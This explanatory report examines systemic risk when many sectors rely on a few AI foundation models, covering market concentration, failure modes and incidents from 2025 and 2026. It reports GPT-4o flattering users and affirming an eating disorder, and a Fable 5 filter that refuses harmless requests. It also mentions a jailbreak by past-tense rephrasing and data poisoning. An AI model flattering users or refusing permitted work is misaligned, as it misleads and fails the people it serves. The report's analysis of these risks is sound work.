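# Systemic risk when many sectors depend on a few AI foundation models

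## What is the worry when many sectors use the same few AI models?

Hospitals, banks, law firms, software companies and governments increasingly do part of their work with AI models built by a handful of companies. A single model can be general enough to serve all of them. The worry is that a fault in such a model would affect otherwise unconnected organisations all at the same time.

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a software firm in three different countries all use the same AI model. Doctors at the hospital use it to turn recorded consultations into notes for patients' files, the bank uses it to sort alerts about possible fraud, and the software firm's programmers use it to write and check code. The three have no customers, owners or staff in common, and they do not lend to or buy from one another. But if the model stops working, their work is disrupted at the same time.

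### What the three organisations share

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term *foundation model* in a Stanford University study, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. It means a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many organisations can adapt to many tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished, and other people build the system that does the actual job. A provider is a company that trains a foundation model or serves it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses a provider's model in its own work or products, as the hospital, the bank and the software firm do. A deployer may not know which model it depends on. For example, the hospital may have bought its note-taking tool from a medical software vendor, which pays the provider.

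Organisations that deploy AI models also share the infrastructure beneath them, without having chosen to. Providers run their models on specialised chips in large data centres, and many rent the space from cloud companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud computing at 67 per cent. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on keeping important services running, describes this infrastructure as more concentrated than the supply of models. A bank that switches providers may therefore still depend on the same data centre.

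Training data is also a shared layer, though a less obvious one. Two providers that share no servers may still train on largely the same web pages, and Bommasani and colleagues expect models trained on similar data to make similar errors. In their example, models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, often relied on the background to identify the object, so that green grass suggested a cow. Switching to another model that relied on the background in the same way would not have helped.

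### Common shocks and contagion

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects the main definitions, including a much-cited one by Kaufman and Scott that contrasts the breakdown of an entire system with the breakdown of its parts. Similarly, systemic risk here means the risk that so many parts of a system fail together that the system stops doing its job. If an AI model that many hospitals use for doctors' notes goes down for an hour, the hospitals all fail in a small way, but doctors can type the notes by hand and patients still get treated. A week-long outage could disrupt treatment if the hospitals no longer have the staff to do the work by hand.

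European law uses the term "systemic risk" somewhat differently. The EU's AI Act ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes a model has such capabilities when its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold may miss a smaller model embedded in critical infrastructure while catching a huge one that few institutions rely on. For the question of dependence, the objection seems right, because the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how many hospitals would stop working without it.

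Three more terms distinguish the ways failures can arise. An idiosyncratic failure has a cause particular to one organisation and unrelated to failures elsewhere. For example, a burst pipe that floods the software firm's own server room does not affect the hospital or the bank. A common shock, such as the loss of the shared model, is one event that hits many organisations at once because they share something. Contagion is the spread of failure from one organisation to another through a link between them. It cannot happen in the case described here because the organisations have no such links.

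Now suppose the two are linked because the bank has lent heavily to the software firm. If the flood stops the firm's sales, the firm misses its loan payments and the bank takes a loss too. Hałaj and Hipp define contagion in much this way in *Decomposing Systemic Risk*, as an initially idiosyncratic problem that becomes more widespread.

Contagion follows a route, and a regulator who knows the route can try to block it, for instance by limiting how much a bank may lend to one borrower. A common shock has no route to block, so cutting every tie between the hospital, the bank and the software firm would not have helped them on the morning the model failed. A different model, or a way of working without any model, would have helped.

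Real events mix common shocks and contagion. If an outage hurts twenty of the bank's borrowers on the same day, a common shock has started contagion. In *Systemic Risk*, a survey of the financial literature, De Bandt and Hartmann treat contagion as central to systemic risk but also include simultaneous instability after an economy-wide shock. The European Central Bank edition (De Bandt and Hartmann, 2000) adds that researchers had trouble designing tests that clearly distinguished contagion from joint crises with a common cause. For shared AI models, the common shock deserves attention first because it needs no links between the organizations it hits.

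### Five ways a shared model can fail its users

The simplest failure is an outage. A software fault, the loss of a data centre, or a denial-of-service attack (flooding a service with requests until it stops responding) can make the model unavailable. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that such an attack on a widely used AI service could disrupt public infrastructure that relies on it. Users notice an outage at once. Staff at a hospital, for example, would see that the tool had stopped, even if they did not know which company in the chain was at fault.

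An error shared by every user of a model is hard to notice. Suppose the model confuses two drugs with similar names in every hospital that uses it. The service is running and the notes read well, so each hospital takes the occasional mistake it finds for a local slip and corrects it. Only someone who compared reports from many hospitals would see the pattern. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that organisations adapting a foundation model had no automatic way to report flaws to its developer, and that pooled reports might reveal a defect in the model itself. Pooling reports across sectors would be harder still, because the same weakness could appear as a wrong drug in one place and a missed fraud in another. Some of these errors also come to light very late. For example, a bank that uses a model to judge loan applications learns that the judgements were bad when the borrowers default.

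A shared model also lets one attack work on every user. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite research in which simple rephrasings, such as putting the request in the past tense, got around that training. An attacker who finds a wording that works can try it on other deployers of the same model. Attacks can also begin before deployment. In data poisoning, which *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) lists among the systemic risks, an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Whether victims notice an attack depends largely on the attacker's aim, because someone demanding a ransom will contact them, while someone copying patient records has good reason to stay hidden.

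Providers also update their models to improve them, fix them or make them cheaper to run, and one update can change a model's behaviour for every deployer. A software firm would probably notice first, because its programmers run automatic tests, and some that used to pass would fail. A hospital is less likely to have a test for whether its notes have become slightly less accurate. The provider's own tests may not show the problem either. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. This was an experiment, not a commercial update, but a provider could make a similar change in good faith and send it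 to everyone.

Withdrawal is the last of the five. A government or court may forbid a model, or its owner may retire it or stop selling it to certain customers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* suggests that providers that enter their customers' lines of business may have an incentive to deny access to competitors. Deployers see a withdrawal as soon as it takes effect, and may get advance notice, but waiting does not help as it can in an outage. The damage depends on substitutability, meaning how quickly and how well a user can replace a failed supplier or input. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are an exception because nobody can recall all the copies, as the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 explains. This also makes their flaws harder to repair, because a correction helps only the users who install it.

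These differences in visibility affect the evidence as well as the harm. Outages and withdrawals leave public traces, but a shared error may go unnoticed until somebody looks for it. Any list of known incidents will therefore probably underrepresent shared errors relative to outages.

### From potatoes to language models

The idea of a monoculture is much older than AI. In a monoculture, most members of a system rely on the same variety, program or model. The usual example is the Irish potato crop of the 1840s, which consisted of a single variety and succumbed to a single rot (Schneier, 2010, *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*).

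Computer security specialists took up the comparison in the 2000s. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows left most of the world's computers open to the same viruses at the same time. The trade association that published the paper had warned against Microsoft during the American antitrust case, but it stated that the seven specialists had reached their conclusions independently. They also noted that spare copies protect against random faults but do little against a weakness that every copy has. By this reasoning, a hospital gains very little by buying a second account with the same AI provider. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, thought that the conventional version of the argument "oversimplifies and misleads", and Schneier, one of the seven, later conceded that computers with the same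 operating system still differ in many other ways.

Two works applied the idea to AI in 2021. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms sharing a more accurate algorithm can make worse hires overall than if each had used its own judgement, even when nothing breaks down. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), however, finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its own model of hiring. Bommasani and colleagues, writing about foundation models, preferred the word *homogenisation*. They argued that machine learning led many applications to share a learning algorithm, deep learning led them to share a network design, and foundation models now lead them to share the model itself. An improvement to the model can benefit everyone who builds on it, but they also inherit its defects. Bommasani and colleagues compared such a defect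 to a faulty part used in many cars or aeroplanes.

Later work has tested and extended this idea. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data appeared to make outcomes more uniform, so that the same people do badly under every system they meet. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applied the argument to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. If most agents run on a few similar models, they may have the same biases and security holes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this "monoculture collapse" and show that it can arise inside a single organisation that runs several agents.

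The *International AI Safety Report*, a review that governments read, devoted a section of its January 2025 edition to market concentration and single points of failure, which are parts whose failure disrupts the larger system. It warned of simultaneous failures across sectors such as finance and health care, and acknowledged that there was no established method for modelling their impact. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and covers the subject only in a short passage in a chapter on institutional challenges. There, Bengio and colleagues write that wide use of a limited number of models "creates shared vulnerabilities across the AI ecosystem". They add that separately developed models may also share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways, which the earlier edition did not say. Both editions describe a plausible mechanism, but neither estimates how likely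 a large joint failure is or how much it would cost, so the risk could still turn out to be minor.

Having many users across different industries can spread the risk of relying on an AI model, but it doesn't always. An insurer with policies on houses in a thousand towns need not fear one fire, because a fire in one town makes a fire in the next no more likely. If all the houses stood on one flood plain, a single flood could damage many of them. A hospital, a bank and a software firm that use the same model could resemble either portfolio. They differ in their work, staff and safeguards, and many of their failures will be purely local, but some of what can go wrong lies in the model they share. Which conditions must hold for a large number of users to spread risk, and do they hold when those users depend on the same few models?

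## How concentrated is the supply of AI models?

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have by far the most paying customers in the best recent data on which AI products American businesses pay for. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), a monthly update by the lead economist of Ramp, a corporate card and expense company, tracks payments by Ramp's customers. In October 2026, 56.8 per cent of these businesses paid for some AI product. Anthropic was paid by 44.8 per cent of them, OpenAI by 40.6 per cent and SpaceXAI by 6.3 per cent.

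Ramp's customers are not typical of all businesses. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a sample of more than 70,000 American companies that leans towards technology and leaves out large enterprises that use other payment systems. Payment records can also miss AI built into products a firm already buys, so they probably understate the use of Google's and Microsoft's AI. Official surveys avoid some of these problems, but their questions are broader. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 20 per cent of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025. Weistroffer (2026), in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*, a European Central Bank (ECB) paper, uses this figure but warns against comparing such surveys directly, because they differ in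 definitions, populations and questions.

A provider's share of AI spending may be very different from the share of firms that pay it. In Kharazian's data, Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and OpenAI's Sol and Astra models together accounted for 69.5 per cent of AI spending in October, so the two leading companies' combined share was at least that high.

The leading providers' share of the text that models process is probably smaller than their share of spending. Spending is a poor guide to how much text a provider's models process, because providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and their prices vary widely. If models priced at a tenth of the usual rate took 10 per cent of spending, they would process slightly more than half of all the text. Kharazian also found that the average price of a token fell by 21 per cent in a month, and that the volume of text was growing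 faster than spending.

### Turning market shares into a number of suppliers

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, write each supplier's share as a fraction of the market, square each fraction and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s<sub>N</sub>²

A monopoly gives H = 1, and ten equal suppliers give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The inverse, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the largest suppliers, so many tiny ones barely change H.

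A firm that pays two providers appears in both of Ramp's percentages, so they need adjusting before H is calculated. One solution is to count each pairing of a firm with a provider. Every 1,000 firms have 448 pairings with Anthropic, 406 with OpenAI and 63 with SpaceXAI, or 917 in total. The shares are then 48.9, 44.3 and 6.9 per cent, so H is about 0.44 and 1/H is about 2.3. This leaves out Google and the smaller providers, so the real value of 1/H is probably somewhat higher.

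If two companies take at least 69.5 per cent of the money, H is lowest when they split that share equally and countless tiny suppliers share the rest. H is then 2 × 0.3475², or about 0.24, so measured by spending, Ramp's customers as a group have the equivalent of at most about four equal-sized suppliers.

### Why there may be fewer suppliers than there seem

The index treats suppliers as separate even if they all depend on the same company. In a hypothetical market, ten note-taking products for hospitals each have a tenth of the market. Four run on provider A's model, three on B's, two on C's and one on D's. A and C rent computers from the same cloud company, B rents from a second and D from a third. All four buy their chips from one maker.

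| Layer | Market shares (per cent) | H | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 10 each | 0.10 | 10 |
| Models | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Clouds | 60, 30, 10 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Chips | 100 | 1.00 | 1 |

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) observe that thousands of companies use AI models that trace back to a very small number of providers. They wrote for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. They attribute the concentration to the high cost of developing and maintaining the models. They also note that employees may use AI embedded in other software without knowing it.

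Developers also train some models on the outputs of others, a process called distillation. The new model can keep running when the original goes down, but it may have learned some of the original's mistakes. Market share figures don't show this connection because they count the two models separately.

Failures at different layers also take effect at different speeds. Losing a cloud company's data centre can stop several providers within minutes. If Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, stopped deliveries, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and a shortage would build up over months as demand grew. Google designs its own chips, so the real chip market is slightly less concentrated than the last row of the table indicates.

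Providers in one country are also subject to the same government's rules. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, warned in a speech that Europe relies on a few advanced models developed mainly in the United States and China. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), she cited an American export-control directive in June that led a provider to suspend two models and abruptly cut off European users. A European bank with two American suppliers would still be exposed to a rule that covered both.

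### Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models, including cheap Chinese ones, give companies an alternative to the leading American providers. But Kharazian (2026), in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, puts open-source models from all countries at only 1 per cent of business spending on AI. Open models may account for a larger share of use, because the figure excludes models that companies run on their own computers and because cheap models can do a lot of work for each dollar spent.

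Kharazian thinks American providers have fended off the Chinese models by offering highly competitive ones at low prices, and that open models matter mainly because they limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. American companies such as Amazon and Meta now release open models too, which may speed up adoption.

More suppliers should make the market less concentrated, and a company that runs its own copy of a model can keep working when the developer's servers fail. But if thousands of companies download the same few models, they share the models' flaws. They also share legal risks, such as a sudden US government ban on Chinese models, which would force many companies to look for replacements at the same time.

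### Why paying for a model is not the same as depending on it

The number of paying customers does not measure how much each firm uses AI. Kharazian's November figures suggest that many firms use it lightly. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month, while the top 1 per cent of firms spent a median of $10,200, more than 600 times as much. That top 1 per cent accounted for 80 per cent of the two leading providers' revenue from businesses in the data. Most of these heavy users were technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital.

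Many of the other firms would probably lose little if their model were unavailable for a day. But spending is only a rough guide to dependence, because a hospital could come to rely on a very cheap model to check drug doses.

Businesses also seem to use models mostly while employees are working. In the third quarter of 2026, Sunday accounted for 6.3 per cent of the week's token use among Ramp's businesses, close to its 6.5 per cent share of ordinary card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. If so, somebody is usually there to notice when a model stops, though they may not be able to do the work without it.

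Many firms also have a second supplier. The shares of firms that pay Anthropic (44.8 per cent) and OpenAI (40.6 per cent) add up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of firms pay for any AI. At least 28.6 per cent must therefore pay both, which is about half of the firms that pay for AI. This is encouraging, but it does not show that these firms could replace one supplier with the other. A firm's programmers may use Claude while its sales staff use ChatGPT, with neither group prepared to switch.

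Evidence is mixed on how easily firms can switch providers. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's businesses in May 2026, and Сизов says companies are willing to switch back and forth as new models come out. Cecchetti and colleagues, however, expect significant costs for a firm that has to change provider after a software fault or a ransomware attack. Belling, a Czech central bank official, writes in the magazine article *Scaling AI in Czech finance* (2026) that exit plans are essential for institutions that depend on a few suppliers. In the same magazine, Ashley Lester of the financial data company MSCI points out that different language models can give very different answers to the same question. This is manageable for a programmer who uses a chatbot for advice, but a bank that has tested a fraud system with one model would have to test it again with another, and could not safely do so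 during an outage.

### Which sectors depend on these models?

Finance has the best evidence, partly because its supervisors ask banks about their use of AI. In a survey of 85 EU banks in spring 2023, most were neither using AI nor planning to use it soon for the tasks the survey covered, and very few used language models. By October 2026, according to Lagarde, nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks, broadly the large ones that the ECB supervises directly, were using generative AI. The two surveys covered different questions and different banks, so the real increase may be smaller than it looks. But Cecchetti and colleagues warned in 2025 that the earlier results were probably out of date.

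Older figures for "AI" can also overstate dependence on outside providers. The banks that used AI in 2023 relied mostly on decision trees and regression, statistical methods that a bank can run itself without a foundation model. The same caution applies to a 2024 survey by the EU's insurance authority, in which half of respondents used AI in non-life business and 24 per cent used it in life insurance.

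Far fewer financial firms let AI act by itself. In a 2026 survey that Lagarde cited, 5 per cent of asset managers gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. A model without that authority can still be critical, for instance if a bank's staff can no longer get through their fraud alerts without it. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Weistroffer's paper found shared risks even among institutions that use AI for different tasks, and called for better data on how they use it. To judge how much a failure would matter, supervisors would need to know which tasks stop without the model and whether the bank has tested a replacement.

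Businesses spend more on AI for software development than for any other work. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Customer service accounted for 13.3 per cent, up from 0.8 per cent in June. A failure during working hours would therefore affect programmers most, but the immediate result would often be late code, a less urgent problem than that of a customer service department that had replaced staff with a chatbot.

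Dependence in law and health care is harder to judge. American surveys in Weistroffer's paper show more AI use in professional services, which normally include law firms, than in manufacturing, but they do not measure how many firms could carry on without it. Hospitals are not among the heavy spenders that Kharazian describes, possibly because they buy AI as part of their medical software.

Cecchetti and colleagues describe how some public bodies in finance buy or subscribe to a ready-made foundation model, train it further on their own data and use it in a controlled internal environment, mainly to protect sensitive information. If the model runs on the public body's own computers, the body is less dependent on the provider's service, because the model can keep working when that service goes down. The model may still have any flaws it had when the public body bought it.

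## Have many users of one AI model already failed at once?

Many users of one AI model have failed at once several times since April 2025, although the recorded damage is small. AI providers have published accounts of outages, a withdrawal and a faulty update, each of which affected a model's users at the same time. Cloud and network companies have described failures in the infrastructure that AI services share. These accounts are good evidence of causes and timing but weaker evidence of harm. A provider can count the requests that failed on its servers, but it usually cannot see what its customers lost.

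### Outages of ChatGPT and Claude

At 11:36 pm Pacific time on 9 June 2025, ChatGPT began to fail for many of its users, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. OpenAI traced the fault to a routine daily update of its servers' operating system. The update restarted a program that manages network connections, which conflicted with another program on the same machines, and the servers lost their routes to the network. OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting them quickly, so its engineers had to reinstall the software on many of them. External measurements by ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring business, fit this explanation.

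Errors peaked at about 35 per cent on ChatGPT and 25 per cent on the API, the connection that deployers' software uses to send requests to a model. The worst period ran from 2 am to 8 am in California, or 10 am to 4 pm in London, so it fell during much of the European working day. Tom's Guide (2025) suggested Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek as substitutes. Someone who wanted help with a letter could switch within minutes, but a company whose software sent requests to OpenAI automatically could switch only if it had already built and tested a connection to another provider.

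Most requests still got through, so trying again often worked. If each attempt had failed independently with a probability of 0.35, three attempts in a row would all have failed about 4 per cent of the time (0.35³). But retries add to the load. If everyone repeated each failed request until it worked, and the error rate stayed at 35 per cent, the average request would take about 1.54 attempts (1/(1 − 0.35)). Traffic would rise by about 54 per cent when capacity was already short, which would probably raise the error rate further.

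Something like this happened on 3 February 2026, when a configuration change disrupted logins and conversations on ChatGPT. OpenAI found that retries overloaded other systems and slowed recovery in one region. Most regions recovered within an hour, but full recovery took nearly three hours.

A longer disruption followed on 23 July 2026. From 7:44 am to 2:26 pm Pacific time, most of the American working day, some users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its coding agent Codex got errors or slow responses. OpenAI blamed failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in and out of one region. After an initial recovery, the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks disrupted the network again. Two days later, according to OpenAI, an incompatible configuration update interrupted the same three products twice, for less than an hour each time.

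Claude has had similar incidents. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) records one on 25 February that lasted about two and a half hours. It affected both models, so customers who kept one as a backup for the other may have gained little. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History*, a third-party tally, lists between 9 and 44 incidents a month from April to September 2026. It counts incidents of any severity, so it overstates how often the service was down.

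Some of these failures reach people through another company's product. On 30 July 2026, users of Copilot, the coding assistant from the software platform GitHub, had trouble using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) attributes this to a fault at an "upstream model provider", and GitHub could only wait for the provider to fix it.

### A network failure that hit rival AI services

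A customer with both ChatGPT and Claude can usually switch when one fails. Switching may not have worked on 18 November 2025, because a failure at Cloudflare disrupted both services. Cloudflare carries traffic to its customers' websites and protects them from attack. It does not run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so the models were probably still working, but many users could not reach them.

Cloudflare (2025) explained that the fault began with a change to a database's permissions. Every few minutes, the company used this database to compile a file for its bot detector, which estimates whether a website visitor is a person or a program. After the change, the file contained duplicate entries and doubled in size. Cloudflare's network distributed the file to all its machines, where it exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that routes traffic. For a while, good and bad files alternated,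 so the network recovered and failed again, and engineers suspected an attack.

Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and every system was working normally by 17:06 UTC, less than six hours after the failure began. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019. It did not list the customers who lost service, but ThousandEyes names X, OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Neither account gives the length of each AI service's outage or the amount customers lost.

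Users' workarounds may also have caused harm. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask themselves afterwards, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved online services. A bank employee who kept working that morning by pasting customer data into an unapproved chatbot, for example, might have created a data breach. The questions are not evidence that such breaches occurred.

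A failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lasted longer but is weaker evidence about AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes about fourteen and a half hours of trouble in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. Three copies of a program updated the network addresses for a database service. AWS ran them independently in separate zones so that losing one would not stop the updates, but all three could change the same records. One copy fell behind and wrote an old address plan over a newer one. Another then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the database with no address.

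Some customers could use copies of their data in other regions. But for about an hour and a half, customers worldwide could not log in to Redshift, a data analysis service, with one common type of account, because the software checked those accounts in Northern Virginia. At call centres that used an AWS product, calls failed and some callers heard busy tones or silence. AWS's account covers the effects on its own services and does not name the AI companies that use them, so it does not show that rival AI models went down together.

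### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Christine Lagarde later cited the directive as a warning to Europe. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a Commerce Department letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had released it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

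The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But under the "deemed export" rule, as the law firm Steptoe explains, giving a foreign national access inside the United States also counts as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off everyone, including American organizations with only American staff.

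Customers had almost no warning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and the company disabled the models that day. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that President Trump had signed an order only ten days earlier to set up a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models before release. Customers who read it would have had little reason to expect a compulsory withdrawal.

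The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which is defending its own product, argues that this was routine defensive work and that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Its argument also matters to customers, because if every provider's models have similar weaknesses, the reason for withdrawing one could apply to the others.

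Evidence on what customers did in the meantime comes mostly from software vendors and advisers. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in Copilot the same day but kept three other Claude models available, so programmers using it could continue with a less capable model. Gartner, a research and advisory company, told clients not to rely on automatic fallback to another Claude model, since a replacement might give worse answers or use software tools differently. Its *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* recommends deciding task by task which work to move to another model, which to pause and which to return to people. Gartner also noted that the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days.

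BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that security experts had already been telling operators of industrial equipment that they did not need Mythos 5, although losing it might have seemed more serious for organisations that used it to find flaws in their software than for other users.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When that happens, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Steptoe's commentator, who had seen Fable refuse bland questions about drug patents, found it "even touchier than before". A company that had tested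 Fable 5 in its first three days would therefore have needed to test it again.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 an OpenAI update unintentionally made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

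The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rewarded agreement because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Nobody seems to have counted how many received bad advice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. The tester knew what to look for, but a person who really had an eating disorder might have welcomed the reply and seen no need to try another model.

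Recognising the problem with GPT-4o took about three days, much longer than detecting the outages. OpenAI's engineers received automatic alerts as soon as the June 2025 outage began, and one of Cloudflare's automated tests found its problem three minutes after customers' first errors. A program can count the errors when a server fails to answer, but a flattering answer arrives on time and reads well. Users also cannot see what the old version would have told them.

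OpenAI's checks before release had failed for similar reasons. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It also expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users had little reason to be on their guard.

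Smaller changes are harder still for one organisation to detect. Suppose an update raises the share of a hospital's AI-written notes that contain a serious error from 2 to 3 per cent. If staff check 100 notes a month, they would find an average of three such notes instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. By the standard formula for comparing a proportion with a known baseline, the hospital would have to check about 1,400 notes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. That would take about 14 months, or one month if 14 such hospitals pooled their results.

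A provider can also deliberately limit a model without telling users. Goldman (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had reversed a policy that covertly restricted Fable 5's use for AI research. A researcher who got poor results under that policy could easily have blamed the difficulty of the problem. The filter Anthropic added in July also made Fable 5 less useful for some work, but users received a notice when it blocked them.

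The Cloudflare failure produced both kinds of fault at once. Websites on the newer version of its software showed error pages. Traffic kept flowing to websites on the older version, but the bot detector gave every visitor a score of zero, as if they were all programs. Sites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people, and their owners might have taken longer to realise why.

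### Which kinds of independence failed?

Many users can spread risk when their failures are independent, but they may fail at the same time or from the same cause. Rival suppliers may also fail together, in which case having a second one doesn't help. Users and suppliers may also be subject to the same government's orders.

| Event | Duration | Timing | Cause | Supplier | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
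| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 5 days | Broken | Broken | Held | Not tested |
| ChatGPT outage, June 2025 | 15 hours | Broken | Broken | Held | Not tested |
| AWS failure, October 2025 | 14.5 hours | Broken | Broken | Unclear for AI services | Not tested |
| Cloudflare failure, November 2025 | 3 hours for most traffic | Broken | Broken | Broken | Not tested |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawal, June 2026 | 19 days for Fable 5 | Broken | Broken | Held | Broken |
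| ChatGPT disruption, July 2026 | Nearly 7 hours | Broken | Broken | Unclear | Not tested |

The table includes only joint failures, so in every row users failed at the same time and from the same cause. It therefore cannot show how common such failures are. The supplier column is more informative. In three of the six events, a customer could have switched to a rival supplier, and only the Cloudflare failure clearly disrupted two leading AI providers at once.

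The withdrawal violated the legal assumption because one order cut off customers in every country. Anthropic's rivals could keep selling their models, but the government could intervene with them too. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Does the small damage show resilience?

The recorded damage is very small. The companies' accounts describe failed requests, blocked logins, lost calls and bad advice. None mentions a death, a bankruptcy, or a hospital or bank that had to close because an AI model failed. Some losses have surely gone unrecorded, since companies have little reason to publish them. But a disaster on the scale of the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, when a faulty security update crashed Windows computers around the world, would have been hard to miss.

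There is some evidence that users are resilient. GitHub had other models ready when Fable 5 disappeared, and the legal AI product Harvey also runs a mix of models, according to Steptoe. Many people can do without AI for a morning or use a rival's chatbot. Most requests succeeded even during the worst hours of the June 2025 outage, which fell during Europe's working day.

But shallow dependence probably explains more of it. Few companies can rebuild their work around a model in three days, so withdrawing Fable 5 at that point tested very little. Even after it returned, many customers did not think they needed it. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a *Financial Times* report from August, found that businesses were trying to control costs by using models more efficiently instead of always choosing the most sophisticated one. Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 had already overtaken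 Fable 5 in business spending. Customers who had chosen a cheaper model would not have suffered much from losing Fable 5.

If users are resilient, the damage from each outage should stay small as they give AI more work, but if they have simply not depended much on AI so far, the damage should grow. The events so far don't show which explanation is right, because most of them happened before businesses had given AI much urgent work. Among Ramp's customers, for example, spending on AI for customer service rose sharply only after June 2026. A company that had replaced its customer service staff with a model and then lost access to it for nineteen days would be much worse off than Fable 5's first customers were.

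## When does having many users spread the risk?

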